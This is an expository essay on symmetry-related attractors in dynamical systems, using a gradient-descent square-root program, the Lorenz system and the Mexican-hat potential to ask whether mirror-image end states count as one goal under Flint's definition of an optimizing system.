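# Symmetry-related attractors and whether equivalent end states form a single goal

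## What does it mean to call an end state a goal?

Many systems, left to themselves, end up in one of a few conditions and stay there. A pendulum comes to rest, and a hot drink cools to room temperature. Mathematicians call such a final condition an attractor. Some systems have several attractors, and sometimes a symmetry, such as a reflection or a rotation, turns each of them into the others. For example, a thin plastic ruler pressed at both ends bows to the left or to the right, and the two shapes are mirror images. Several writers on purpose and optimization have proposed that a system's goal is the attractor it returns to after a disturbance. The ruler is an awkward case for that proposal because its two attractors could be two goals or two ways of meeting one goal.

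A ball rolling in a valley illustrates most of the terms used here. Its state space is the set of all states it can be in, each a combination of position and velocity. Friction drains the ball's energy, so it comes to rest at the lowest point wherever in the valley it is released. That end state is an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby states move towards and then stay in. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the ball ends up there. Complexity Explorer's *basin of attraction*, a glossary entry from the Santa Fe Institute, compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. A perturbation is a disturbance that shifts the system to another state partway through. The ball rolls back after a small push up the slope, but a push over the ridge takes it out of the basin permanently.

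If the valley floor has a second hollow, with a hump between the two, the ball still always comes to rest, but which hollow it rests in depends on which side of the hump it started on.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In *The ground of optimization*, AI alignment researcher Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards one of a set of target configurations, called the target set, from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The definition covers the whole system, without separating an optimizer from the object it optimizes. For example, builders, bricks and blueprint together form a system that tends towards a finished house. If somebody knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

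The target set has to be small compared with the basin. This rules out a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for earlier definitions because it keeps water in a bottle. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the basin and the target set are the same, and a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

Flint measures degrees of robustness by how many features of the system one can disturb, and how strongly, before the tendency fails. The ball in the valley still reaches the bottom after changes to its position or velocity, but a cube in its place would not roll down. With a robot added to get the ball down, the system also tolerates a barrier across the slope, but it gains a new weakness because changing one bit in the robot's memory may be enough to stop it.

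A reviewer commenting under the essay thought the clause about perturbations was redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, from which it converges as it would from any other. That seems right for pushes that move a system around its state space. But the definition then depends entirely on which states one includes in the target set, and this creates a problem for the essay's first example.

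### A program with two answers

The example is a few lines of Python that compute the square root of two. The program searches for the number x that makes

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

as small as possible. A square cannot fall below zero, and this one reaches zero when x² = 2. The search method is gradient descent: start from a guess, work out the slope of f there, move the guess a little way downhill, and repeat. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts one thousandth of it from the guess. A guess of 1.0 has a slope of −4, so the next guess is 1.004. Near the answer each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error, and after more than a thousand steps the slope is so close to zero that the program stops, at 1.41421356.

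Flint was interested in what happens when someone interferes with the run. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the current guess with another number, the next step begins to correct the error. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint therefore describes the basin as every number the variable can hold, and the target set as "just the single configuration" in which the variable equals the square root of two.

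But f has two lowest points, because the square of −√2 is also 2. Start from −1.0 and the slope is +4, the next guess is −1.004, and the run copies the earlier one step for step with the sign reversed, until it stops at −1.41421356. Overwrite 1.3 with −1.3 in the middle of a run and the program converges perfectly well, to a different number from the one it was approaching. (A guess of exactly zero, where the slope vanishes, never moves, and guesses beyond about 22 in either direction overshoot by more at every step.)

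This is a small slip in an introductory example, and it can be fixed either by keeping +√2 as the only target and cutting the basin down to starting values that lead there, or by keeping nearly the whole basin and putting both roots in the target set. Both versions satisfy the definition, since even two numbers are a very small set beside the roughly 18 billion billion values that a Python variable of this kind can store. But they describe the program's goal differently. With both roots in the target set, the program has one goal, to find a number whose square is 2. If +√2 is the only target, a run that starts from −1.0 either fails or has some other goal.

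The general definition allows the larger set. Flint describes a system evolving towards "one of" a set of configurations, and some of his examples have many members in that set, such as a valley with several low points or a tree that can reach full size in any number of shapes. A perturbation may change which member the system reaches. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, took the target set of gradient descent to be all the local minima, meaning every point lower than its surroundings. On Shah's reading, the only thing wrong with the square-root example is the word "single". The essay's later discussion of gradient descent assumes a convex function, one shaped like a bowl with no humps, so the problem does not arise there. The function (x² − 2)² is not convex, because it has a hump of height 4 at zero, between the two roots.

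Which repair is better depends on what the answer is for. By convention, the sign √ means the positive root, so someone who asks Python for the square root of two and gets −1.414 has received a wrong answer. A carpenter working out the diagonal of a square metre of board would also call it wrong. But f is exactly zero at both roots, and nothing in the code favours either.

Even runs that reach the same root do not all end in exactly the same configuration. The program as printed stops once the slope falls below a hundred-millionth, which happens slightly short of the root, so runs from different positive guesses halt at numbers that agree to only about eight decimal places. In the later example, Flint also insists that the configurations of a computer are physical arrangements of its atoms, and a vast number of those arrangements store the same number. Nobody would count these as separate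 goals. Some end states have therefore already been grouped together before anyone mentions a goal, and the open question is whether the two roots belong in the same group.

### Symmetry, group and orbit

The two roots are related by a symmetry. *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) traces the modern idea of symmetry to a seventeenth-century notion of parts that can be swapped without changing the whole, like the left and right halves of a figure. More generally, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves some chosen feature unchanged.

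Six dinner guests sit at a round table. If everybody moves one chair to the left, each guest has a new chair but the same neighbour on either side, so the move is a symmetry with respect to neighbours. Moves of two, three, four or five chairs are also symmetries, as is staying put. These six moves form a group, which is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. A move of two chairs followed by a move of three is a move of five, and a move of four chairs undoes a move of two by bringing everybody back to where they began. Applying every move in the group to one seating gives six seatings, which are the orbit of the original.

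Every seating belongs to exactly one orbit, so orbits are useful for counting. Six guests can fill six chairs in 720 ways, and the group of rotations sorts these into 120 orbits of six. If the host cares only about who sits on whose left, there are therefore 120 different plans. If the host cares only about who sits beside whom, reversing the order around the table makes no difference either, and the number falls to 60. If left and right matter and one chair is in a draught, so that it also matters who sits there, all 720 seatings are different plans. With the same guests and chairs, the number of plans depends on which differences matter to the host.

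For the square-root program, the relevant transformation is changing the sign of x, which leaves f(x) unchanged. Its group has two members, changing the sign and doing nothing. The orbit of 1.3 contains 1.3 and −1.3, and the orbit of 0 contains only 0. The two roots are versions of one another in the precise sense that they form a single orbit.

Symmetry cannot be the only reason for grouping end states into a single goal. The same tree could mature into a shape that forks near the ground or one that forks near the top. These shapes are not reflections or rotations of each other, yet both belong to the tree's target set.

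### Counting end states and counting goals

How many end states a system has is a question about its dynamics, but the answer also depends partly on definitions. Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, wanted an attractor to be irreducible, so each separate piece of an attracting set should count by itself. In his definition, one state leads to another if some sequence of small nudges can carry the system from the first to the second, however small the nudges have to be. An attractor is then a class of states that all lead to one another and to nothing outside the class. Small nudges cannot carry the program from +√2 over the hump to −√2, because the slope keeps pushing the guess back, so the roots are two attractors. In a system where nothing moves on its own, small nudges can add up to carry it from any state to any other. Ruelle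 remarks that one could then call every point an attractor or the whole space a single one, and he chooses the whole space.

Milnor (1985) wrote in *On the Concept of Attractor* that there was still no agreement on the most useful definition. Under Milnor's definition, a randomly chosen starting point must have some chance of ending up in the attractor, and no smaller closed set may attract essentially the same starting points. Any finite union of attractors is then also an attractor, so the program has three within its working range: +√2, −√2 and the pair. Only the individual roots are minimal attractors, meaning that they contain no smaller attractor. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Attractor*, builds minimality into the definition and calls an attractor the smallest unit that does not split into attractors with distinct basins. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the program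 has two smallest end states under either definition and the definitions differ only on whether to call the pair an attractor as well.

Flint treats "target configuration set" and "attractor" as two names for the same thing. This is true of a system with a single low point, but if there are two low points, it depends on the definition of an attractor. The terms still match if a union of attractors counts as an attractor, but not if an attractor must be irreducible.

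Counting goals is harder because it requires an account of what a goal is. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, roughly one that a continuing flow of energy keeps from running down. He argues that this explains the traditional signs of purpose, including equifinality (reaching the same end from different beginnings) and persistence despite disturbance. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) applies the idea to Lenia, a simulated world of lifelike moving patterns. The attractor there is the pattern's own self-maintaining form, so its goal, if it has one, is to keep existing as a recognizable pattern. Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so the strict far-from-equilibrium condition would exclude it. In the paper's restatement of Heylighen, a system is goal-directed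 to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin.

When that measure is applied to the program, the result depends on whether the two roots count as one goal or two. Overwriting 1.3 with −1.3 moves the program out of the basin of +√2 but leaves it inside the combined basin of the two roots. This is a failure of persistence if the roots are separate goals and a successful recovery if they form a single goal. Equifinality depends on the same choice, because runs from 1.0 and −1.0 reach the same end only if the two roots are the same end.

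Some philosophers would reject the measure altogether. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau observes that a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom whichever way it is pushed, yet nobody thinks it is pursuing anything. He contrasts it with the kidneys and muscles that together keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, which he accepts as real goal-directedness. Ernest Nagel tried to separate the two kinds of system by adding structural conditions, one version of which would require at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau replies that a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath is pulled back by both gravity and magnetism, but the magnet doesn't make it goal-directed. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, because such conditions leave out value.

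*Defining optimization*, a page on open problems in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), accepts the consequence that Bedau finds absurd and counts simple attractors as optimizers, though boring ones. That is reasonable for a definition of optimization, which need not match everything people mean by a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that goal-directedness is only a measure of how well some formal model fits a system, not an objective quantity.

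These positions differ on whether the square-root program has a goal in any serious sense, but none of them determines the number of goals from the number of attractors alone. If Bedau is right that goals involve value, it matters whether the two roots are equally good, and for what. If a goal belongs to the model that an observer fits, one observer can write "+√2" into the model and another "any x with x² = 2". Both models describe a run from 1.0 equally well, but they make different predictions for a run from −1.0. Even someone who accepts that goals are attractors has to decide whether a pair of attractors can form one goal, and on what grounds.

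## What makes two attractors equivalent?

Two attractors are fully equivalent only if the symmetry between them holds for the whole motion as well as for the places where it stops. Suppose a valley has two equally deep hollows at the same distance from a hump between them, but a long gentle slope leads into the left hollow and a short steep one into the right. Swapping left and right exchanges the resting places but not the routes to them, and a ball dropped at random is more likely to end up on the left.

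### Equivariance

The name for this condition is equivariance. Let F be the rule that takes a system from its present state x to its next one (a capital letter, because f already stands for the function that the square-root program minimizes), and let g be a transformation of states, such as a reflection. The system is equivariant under g if

F(gx) = gF(x)

for every state x. In words, as Sinha and Kooloth (2026) explain in *On Entropic Characterization of Symmetry Breaking in Equivariant Dynamical Systems I*, it makes no difference whether one transforms a state before it evolves or afterwards.

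One step of the square-root program, with its step size of 0.001, is

F(x) = x(1 − 0.004(x² − 2)).

The bracket contains x only as x², so changing the sign of x changes only the sign of the result. The run from −1.0 therefore matched the run from 1.0 with every sign reversed.

The one-step condition extends to any number of steps. Two steps from gx lead to F(F(gx)) = F(gF(x)) = gF(F(x)), which is the transformed version of two steps from x, and the same reasoning applies to further steps. So g turns every possible trajectory into another possible trajectory. *Koopman Operator Methods for Global Phase Space Exploration of Equivariant Dynamical Systems* (Sinha, Nandanoori and Yeung, 2020) defines a symmetry of a dynamical system in this way, both for systems that change continuously and for those that move in steps.

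Applying g to every state in an attractor A gives another set of states, gA. If a run from x ends up in A, the run from gx ends up in gA. States near gA therefore move towards it, so gA is also an attractor, and its basin is the transformed basin of A. The two attractors are also equally stable. *World in a mirror*, a chapter of the online textbook ChaosBook, notes that a symmetry preserves the rates at which small disturbances grow or die away. In the square-root program, the error shrinks at the same rate near either root.

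Equal chances also require an assumption about where runs begin. If every set of starting states is as likely as its transformed version, the two basins are equally likely to contain the starting point, so each attractor receives the same share of runs. Guesses drawn evenly from −10 to 10 reach each root half the time, while guesses drawn from 0 to 10 always reach the positive one, even though the dynamics are equally symmetric in both cases. In practice, the dynamics and the distribution of starting states are both only approximately symmetric. Ashwin, Coombes and Nicks (2015) remark in *Mathematical frameworks for oscillatory network dynamics in neuroscience* that no real system is perfectly symmetric, although many good models are.

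This kind of symmetry is easy to confuse with a symmetry of the evaluation, which maps each state to one that counts as equally good. The square-root program has both, since f(−x) = f(x). Under gradient descent, a symmetry of the evaluation is also a symmetry of the first kind if it preserves distances, as reflections and rotations do. Other symmetries of the evaluation may not be. For example, doubling x and halving y leaves the error (xy − 2)² unchanged but changes how gradient descent behaves. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves from (1, 1) to (1.02, 1.02). Doubling x and halving y turns these points into (2, 0.5) and (2.04, 0.51), but a step from (2, 0.5) leads to (2.01, 0.54).

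### Why copies never partly overlap

Under the usual definition, a transformed attractor gA is either exactly the same set as the original attractor A or has no state in common with it. Schenker and Swift state this result in *Observing the Symmetry of Attractors*.

Under their definition, a set of states A is an attractor if it meets three conditions. Trajectories that start near A stay near it. Every state in some open region around A converges to A. And a single trajectory inside A repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to every state in A.

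Suppose that A and gA share a state z. Because z belongs to A, there is a region around z from which every trajectory converges to A. The trajectory that fills gA passes arbitrarily close to z, so it enters this region and converges to A. It also keeps returning to every part of gA, so all of gA must lie inside A. The same argument with the two sets exchanged shows that A lies inside gA, so they are the same set.

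Schenker and Swift call the open basin crucial, because without it a trajectory could pass close to z and escape. In *The Structure of Symmetric Attractors*, Melbourne, Dellnitz and Golubitsky (1993) instead prove the dichotomy from stability, which means that any trajectory that comes close enough to A stays close to A forever. They credit the result to earlier work by Pascal Chossat and Golubitsky. Both proofs need a condition that prevents a trajectory from escaping once it has approached A.

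The dichotomy also requires that a single trajectory fill the attractor, because it holds only for attractors that do not split into smaller ones. Milnor's definition counts a union of attractors as an attractor. Suppose a third of a turn sends attractor A to B, B to C and C to A. It then sends the union of A and B to the union of B and C. These two unions share B but are not identical, so the dichotomy fails for them.

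It also fails for riddled basins, which Lai, Grebogi and colleagues describe in *Riddling bifurcation in chaotic dynamical systems* as full of holes that belong to the basin of another attractor. Symmetric systems are a natural place to find them. If a state x is its own mirror image, so that gx = x, then gF(x) = F(gx) = F(x), and the next state is also its own mirror image. A trajectory that starts exactly on a mirror line therefore never leaves it, which is why the square-root program stays at 0 if it starts there. Such a line may contain a chaotic attractor, where neighbouring trajectories keep separating and the motion never settles into a repeating pattern.

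An equilateral triangle has three mirror lines, which cross at its centre. Each line can contain a chaotic attractor that includes the centre. These three attractors are copies of one another, but they are different sets. This is possible if most states near a line end up on it, while others pass close to the centre and move towards another line. No attractor then has a region around it from which every state converges to it.

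Schenker and Swift argue that a properly defined attractor in a physical application should have an open basin, because noise destroys an attractor without one. The same reasoning applies to goals. If arbitrarily small nudges can dislodge a system from an attractor, that attractor would be a poor candidate for a target set in Flint's sense.

The dichotomy also gives a quick test of symmetry. If an attractor contains a state on a mirror line, its reflection contains that state too, so the attractor must be symmetric about the line. Melbourne and colleagues build on this fact to show that some kinds of partial symmetry are impossible. For example, a continuous map of the plane with all the symmetries of a regular hexagon cannot have an attractor with exactly the symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

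### Counting the copies

Since copies never partly overlap, one can count them. Suppose the group has |G| members, of which |H| leave the attractor as a whole where it is. Each copy then comes from exactly |H| of the transformations, because following any one of those |H| with a given transformation produces the same copy. The number of copies, including the original, is therefore

|G| / |H|.

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: three reflections, two rotations and doing nothing. In a system with these symmetries, an attractor that only doing nothing leaves unchanged has six copies, including itself. A resting point on only one mirror line has three, because reflection in that line leaves it in place, and a resting point at the centre has one.

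The Lorenz system shows how the number can change while the equations keep the same symmetry. Edward Lorenz obtained it by drastically simplifying the equations for a fluid heated from below. With dashes for rates of change, it is

x′ = σ(y − x), y′ = ρx − y − xz, z′ = xy − bz.

Lorenz set σ to 10 and b to 8/3, and varied ρ, which represents the strength of the heating. Changing the signs of x and y together reverses the signs of their rates of change and leaves the rate of change of z the same, so the system is equivariant under a half-turn about the z-axis. The symmetry group has two members, the half-turn and the identity.

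When ρ is below 1, every trajectory goes to the origin, where the fluid is still. The half-turn leaves the origin in place, so there is 2/2 = 1 copy. Just above 1, the origin becomes unstable and two stable resting points appear, where the fluid circulates steadily in one direction or the other. At ρ = 10 they lie at (4.9, 4.9, 9) and (−4.9, −4.9, 9). The half-turn swaps them, so only doing nothing leaves either one in place, and there are 2/1 = 2 copies. Above 24.74 these points are unstable too. At ρ = 28, Lorenz's best-known case, the trajectory circles one of them a few times, crosses over, circles the other, and continues irregularly and indefinitely. The half-turn moves nearly every state on this attractor but maps the attractor as a whole onto itself, so there is again 2/2 = 1 copy.

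The subgroup in the rule must be the one that preserves the whole attractor. Schenker and Swift call this the attractor's average symmetry and distinguish it from the instantaneous symmetry, which each state on the attractor has. Melbourne and colleagues cite an experiment by Gollub and co-workers that seems to show the difference. Gollub's team vibrated a layer of fluid so strongly that its surface varied chaotically, with no visible pattern at any moment. When they averaged the light passing through each point over time, a regular pattern appeared that matched the symmetry of the apparatus. Melbourne and colleagues believe the attractor itself has this symmetry, though they say such claims are hard to prove rigorously for equations of this kind.

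A partial view can make an attractor look more symmetric than it is. Schenker and Swift give the example of two points, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), in a plane where the symmetry reverses the sign of the first coordinate. This set is not symmetric, because its mirror image is (1, 0) and (−1, 1). But someone who records only the first coordinate sees −1 and 1, which are symmetric. Schenker and Swift show that if the recorded quantities are well chosen, such false symmetry occurs only by coincidence, and that almost any small symmetric change to the set removes it.

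The number of copies can grow very quickly when the symmetry consists of reordering identical parts. *Between Synchrony and Turbulence* (2021) studies collections of identical oscillators, including a state of eight in which four move together, another two move together, and the last two each move separately. There are 40,320 ways to reorder eight oscillators, and 48 of them only shuffle members within the two synchronized clusters. The state therefore has as many as 40,320/48 = 840 versions. (If the group is continuous, as with all rotations of a circle, the copies can form an unbroken curve and there is nothing to divide.)

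### The basins of the square-root program

Equivariance guarantees that the basins of +√2 and −√2 are mirror images, but it does not determine their shape. Moderate guesses converge to the root with the same sign. However, the multiplier 1 − 0.004(x² − 2) falls as the guess gets larger. It reaches zero at x² = 252, or |x| = 15.87, and beyond that point a single step changes the sign of the guess. At x² = 502, or |x| = 22.4, the multiplier reaches −1. A guess of exactly that size alternates between plus and minus 22.4 forever, and any larger guess grows in size at every step and diverges.

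For starting guesses between 15.87 and 22.4, the result depends on how many times the sign changes. A start at 20 has a multiplier of −0.592, so the next guess is −11.84. That is inside the range where the sign stays the same, so the run continues to −5.30 and eventually to −√2. A start at 22 goes to −20.42, which is still outside that range, and then to 13.46, so it ends at +√2. Working backwards from 15.87 gives the starting guesses at which the number of sign changes goes up by one.

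| Starting guess | Sign changes | End state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15.87 | 0 | +√2 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | 1 | −√2 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | 2 | +√2 |
| 22.12 to 22.35 | 3 | −√2 |
| 22.35 to 22.39 | 4 | +√2 |

The bands continue indefinitely towards 22.4, each about a fifth as wide as the one before. Negative guesses follow the same pattern with the roots exchanged. Of positive guesses spread evenly from 0 to 22.4, about 76 per cent reach +√2 and 24 per cent reach −√2. Prediction becomes impractical near 22.4. For example, a guess recorded as 22.35, correct to two decimal places, could end at either root.

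### Treating mirror images as one state

The complication disappears if one stops asking about the sign. Let y = x², so that each pair of guesses x and −x becomes a single number. The program's rule for y is

y → y(1 − 0.004(y − 2))².

This is the quotient of the original system, the smaller state space in which each orbit of the symmetry group counts as one point. It has its own dynamics because the original system is equivariant. Guesses of 20 and −20 lead to −11.84 and 11.84, which are also mirror images, so y = 400 is always followed by y = 140.2. If the program treated positive and negative guesses differently, the next value of y could depend on the sign of the guess, and then y alone would not determine it.

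The quotient has one attractor, y = 2. Its basin is the interval from 0 to 502, except for the isolated points 252, 441.0, 489.3 and so on, which are the squares of the boundaries in the table. A run that starts exactly on one of these points lands on 0 and stays there. Every other run that starts in the interval reaches 2, so a guess recorded as 22.35 is as safe a start as 1.5 unless it lies exactly on a boundary, which is unlikely.

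It can be easy to predict that a system will reach one of a pair of attractors but very hard to predict which one. If we describe the program as looking for a number whose square is 2, we can forecast the result of almost any run that does not diverge, but if we describe it as looking for +√2, we have to know the starting guess precisely and follow every change of sign. This is a practical reason to treat the two roots as a single target, though not a conclusive one, since a carpenter may need the positive root.

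Quotients save work in other systems too. *World in a mirror* divides a symmetric state space into matching tiles and follows the dynamics in only one of them, using a symmetry to move the trajectory back whenever it leaves. For the square-root program, the tile is the set of non-negative guesses. Sinha and colleagues use the same idea to model a whole system from data. They fit a model to one region, then use the symmetry to derive models for the matching regions without data from those regions.

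But a quotient can make a system look more settled than it is. Suppose the program also reversed the sign of the guess after every step. The modified rule would still be equivariant, and y would evolve exactly as before and settle at 2, so someone watching only y could not tell the two programs apart. The guess, however, would end up alternating between +√2 and −√2. The two roots would then form a single attractor that the reflection maps onto itself, and the counting rule would give one copy instead of two.

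### When mirror-image attractors merge

A change in the strength of some influence can also turn two attractors into one. The standard example is the map

x → ax − x³,

where a is a number that one can adjust. This is the square-root program in different units. If one measures the guesses in multiples of 15.81, the program's rule becomes this map with a = 1.008. A program with step size s corresponds to a = 1 + 8s, so raising a amounts to taking bigger steps.

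For a between 1 and 2, the map has two attractors, the resting points √(a − 1) and −√(a − 1). Above 2 (a step size above 0.125), the steps overshoot far enough to make these points unstable. As a increases, the system first alternates between two values on the same side of zero, then cycles through four, then eight, and later moves chaotically. There are still two mirror-image attractors, one positive and one negative.

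Dummit (2025), in *Dynamics of One-Parameter Families*, proves that the two attractors stay separate for a up to 3√3/2, or about 2.598. For positive x, the map's largest value is 2(a/3)^(3/2), at x = √(a/3), and its value is negative only when x is greater than √a. If the largest value is no greater than √a, a run that starts between zero and that largest value can never become negative. The two quantities are equal at a = 3√3/2. Above this threshold, some positive numbers in that range lead to negative ones, and by symmetry some negative numbers lead back.

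At a = 2.5, a run from 0.5 stays positive forever. At a = 2.7, it goes to 1.225, 1.469, 0.795 and 1.644. The last value is just above √2.7 = 1.643, so the next one is negative, at −0.006. Zero is unstable, so the run then moves away from it on the negative side, and its distance from zero grows by a factor of about 2.7 per step at first. Later it can cross back in the same way. One attractor now covers both sides, except in occasional narrow windows of a where a stable cycle returns. For the square-root program, this change would come at a step size of almost exactly 0.2.

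The dichotomy explains why the merger is abrupt. At a = 2.598 the positive attractor has grown until it reaches zero, where it meets its mirror image. The two cannot still be separate attractors, because they would then share a state without being the same set, which the dichotomy rules out. Neither half is an attractor by itself, because a tiny nudge at zero can move the system into the other half. Since small nudges lead from each half to the other, the two already form one attractor by Ruelle's definition.

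Mathematicians call this a symmetry-increasing bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the kind of behaviour a system has as some quantity varies. Chossat and Golubitsky observed in computer experiments that symmetry-increasing bifurcations seem to be the norm for maps of the plane with the symmetries of a regular polygon. Melbourne and colleagues attribute them to collisions between copies of an attractor.

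Attractors can merge in stages. *Symmetry and Dynamics of A Magnetic Oscillator* describes a system in which four small chaotic attractors merge in pairs, and the resulting two then merge into one. The counting rule gives these counts of four, two and one for a group of four transformations when one, two and then all four of them preserve the attractor. An attractor can also split. In *Chaos in Coupled Heteroclinic Cycles and its Piecewise-Constant Representation* (2022), a single attractor breaks into three symmetric ones as a parameter falls below about 14.5. The paper then analyzes only one of the three because the others behave identically.

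In the quotient of ax − x³, where x and −x count as one state, there is one attractor both below and above a = 2.598, so nothing merges and the attractor only gets slightly larger. Without the quotient, it can be hard to tell how many attractors there are near that value. Just above it, a run may stay on one side of zero for a long time, and if it ends before the first crossing, it would look exactly like evidence for two separate attractors. Schenker and Swift point out that an automatic method based on averages would need an extremely long run to recognize the merged attractor's symmetry, whereas a person can see it in a plot from a single crossing.

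## What does a system settle on in the Mexican-hat potential?

Reflections and reorderings turn an attractor into a finite number of separate copies. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation through any angle, can join the copies into an unbroken curve. The standard example is the Mexican-hat potential, a surface with a bump in the middle and a circular trough around it. A ball on this surface comes to rest in the trough, but where in the trough depends on how it started.

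### A ball on the hat

At a distance r from the centre, the height of the surface is

V = (r² − 1)²/4.

The bump is 1/4 high, and the bottom of the trough is the circle r = 1, where the height is zero. Since V depends only on r, rotating the hat about its centre changes nothing.

Suppose there is so much friction that the ball's velocity is always proportional to the slope under it. This is gradient descent in continuous time. The steepest way down always points straight towards the centre or straight away from it, so the ball's distance changes but its angle θ does not:

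r′ = r − r³, θ′ = 0.

A ball released at (0.3, 0.4) starts at a distance of 0.5. After one unit of time its distance is 0.84, after three units it is 0.996, and the ball ends up at (0.6, 0.8), on the same ray from the centre. A ball placed exactly on the centre stays there. (With less friction, a ball could overshoot or slide some way around the trough, but it would still normally stop somewhere on the circle.)

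For this ball, the curvature of the surface is the rate at which a small displacement shrinks. Across the trough, the second derivative of V is 3r² − 1, which equals 2 at the bottom. Along the trough it is 0, because the height never changes. If a push moves the ball outwards from r = 1 to r = 1.1, the ball is back at r = 1.012 after one unit of time. After a push of 30 degrees along the trough, the ball stays at its new position.

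Each point on the circle therefore attracts only the ray that leads to it. This ray is not an open basin, because a starting point slightly to one side leads to a different end point. Since the ray has no width, a randomly chosen start has no chance of leading to a point picked in advance. The circle as a whole has an open basin, which is the entire plane except the centre.

The definitions of an attractor differ more here than they did for the two square roots. Ruelle's definition gives one attractor, the whole circle, because tiny nudges can add up to carry the ball from any point on it to any other. The circle also counts as an attractor under Milnor's definition, but so does every arc of it, since an arc attracts a wedge of the plane. Every arc contains shorter arcs, so there is no minimal attractor. Schenker and Swift's definition gives no attractor, because a single point has no open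 basin and no trajectory visits the whole circle, since nothing on it moves.

Flint's idea of a target set gives a clearer answer, because it depends on recovery from perturbations. Any small push along the trough moves the ball permanently away from its end point, and a push near the end of an arc can move it out of the arc. The whole circle is the smallest set that the ball returns to after every small push. This is a stronger reason for grouping end states than the square-root program offered, because that program returns to the same root after a small push.

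A lack of correction can also be useful. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) discusses neural models in which a ring of resting states stores an animal's heading. The network corrects disturbances that take it off the ring, but it has to keep changes along the ring because they record which way the animal has turned. In a simple example with a line instead of a ring, the rates of return are 2 across the line and 0 along it, as on the hat. In such models, the position on the ring matters even though the dynamics favour no position.

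### Spontaneous symmetry breaking

A ball at the centre of the hat is in a symmetric state, because rotating the hat leaves it where it is. A ball resting at (0.6, 0.8) is not in a symmetric state, because a quarter turn moves it to (−0.8, 0.6). Physicists call this second case spontaneous symmetry breaking, which *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) defines as a stable state lacking a symmetry that the laws governing the system have. The laws are still symmetric, so every rotated version of the state is an equally good resting place.

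In many materials the hat appears only on cooling. Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions describes the free energy of a material, the quantity that it minimizes at a given temperature, by a formula like

(c/2)r² + r⁴/4,

where c falls as the material cools. In a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction within a plane, r is the strength of the overall magnetization and θ is its direction. While c is positive, the only minimum is at r = 0, where the atoms point in all directions and cancel out. At the critical temperature c passes through zero, and below it the centre becomes a bump with a circle of minima around it, at r = √(−c). When c = −1, the formula is the hat potential V minus a constant of 1/4. The magnet then has to acquire a direction, but the formula does not favour one.

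The flat trough has a physical consequence called the Goldstone mode. Imagine a long row of balls, each on its own hat, with springs that pull neighbouring balls towards the same angle. Turning the whole row through one angle costs no energy, because each ball stays at the bottom of its trough and no spring stretches. If the angle varies gradually along the row, the springs stretch a little. Suppose each spring's energy is half the square of the difference in angle. A full turn spread evenly over 100 springs then costs about 0.2 units of energy, and over 10,000 springs only 0.002. The Goldstone mode is a wave of this kind, and the energy needed to start one approaches zero as the wavelength grows. Moving the balls up the sides of their troughs has no such discount. Sound waves in a crystal are an example, as Wallace (2018), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Quantum Systems*, explains,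 because a crystal could sit anywhere in space and shifting all of it costs nothing. (The Higgs field in particle physics also has a hat-shaped potential, but its symmetry is a gauge symmetry, which is a different matter.)

### A slight tilt

Explicit symmetry breaking means that the laws themselves, or some outside influence, favour one of the alternatives. On the hat, this could be a slight tilt to the right, which subtracts εx from the height, where x is the horizontal coordinate and ε is a small number. The trough now has a lowest point on the right and a highest point on the left. A ball in the trough moves according to

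θ′ = −ε sin θ,

to a good approximation, with θ measured from the lowest point. Only the lowest point is stable, so the circle of end states has become a single one.

The ball takes a long time to reach the lowest point. With a tilt of ε = 0.01, a ball released halfway up the bump, a quarter turn away from the lowest point, comes within 0.01 of the trough in about 2.5 units of time. It then takes about 470 more to get within one degree of the lowest point. A tilt a tenth as large would make this second stage ten times as long. Near the lowest point, a displacement along the trough shrinks at a rate of ε, 200 times slower than a displacement across it.

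Even a very small tilt therefore completely changes the final outcome but hardly affects the motion over short periods. In ten units of time, this ball moves at most six degrees along the trough. An observer would see a ring of apparently stable end states over that period, but only one over a thousand units.

Real rings are unlikely to be perfectly flat. Ságodi and colleagues made small random changes to the connections in a six-neuron model of a fruit fly's sense of direction, and its ring of resting states broke up into 2 to 12 separate states, alternately stable and unstable. The ring still survived as a path that the network approached quickly and then moved along slowly. They apply a general theorem that guarantees the path will survive small changes if the original ring attracts nearby states strongly enough. The speed along the path is proportional to the size of the change.

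They also trained artificial neural networks to remember a direction. Most of the networks that did well had a slow ring with a few stable points on it. Over the 256 time steps used in training, networks with different numbers of stable points could perform equally well. Over longer periods, their memories drifted to the nearest stable point, so networks with fewer stable points made larger errors.

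### Stability up to symmetry

Mathematicians call a state a relative equilibrium if it moves only along its own orbit or does not move at all. Every point in the trough of the untilted hat is one, because it does not move. If something stirs the hat so that θ′ = 0.1 instead of 0, the ball still slides down into the trough, but then it circles forever, taking about 63 units of time per lap. The centre is now its only resting place, though each point in the trough is still a relative equilibrium. Siminos and Cvitanović (2010), in *Continuous symmetry reduction and return maps for high-dimensional flows*, treat the motionless circle as the special case in which the speed along the orbit is zero.

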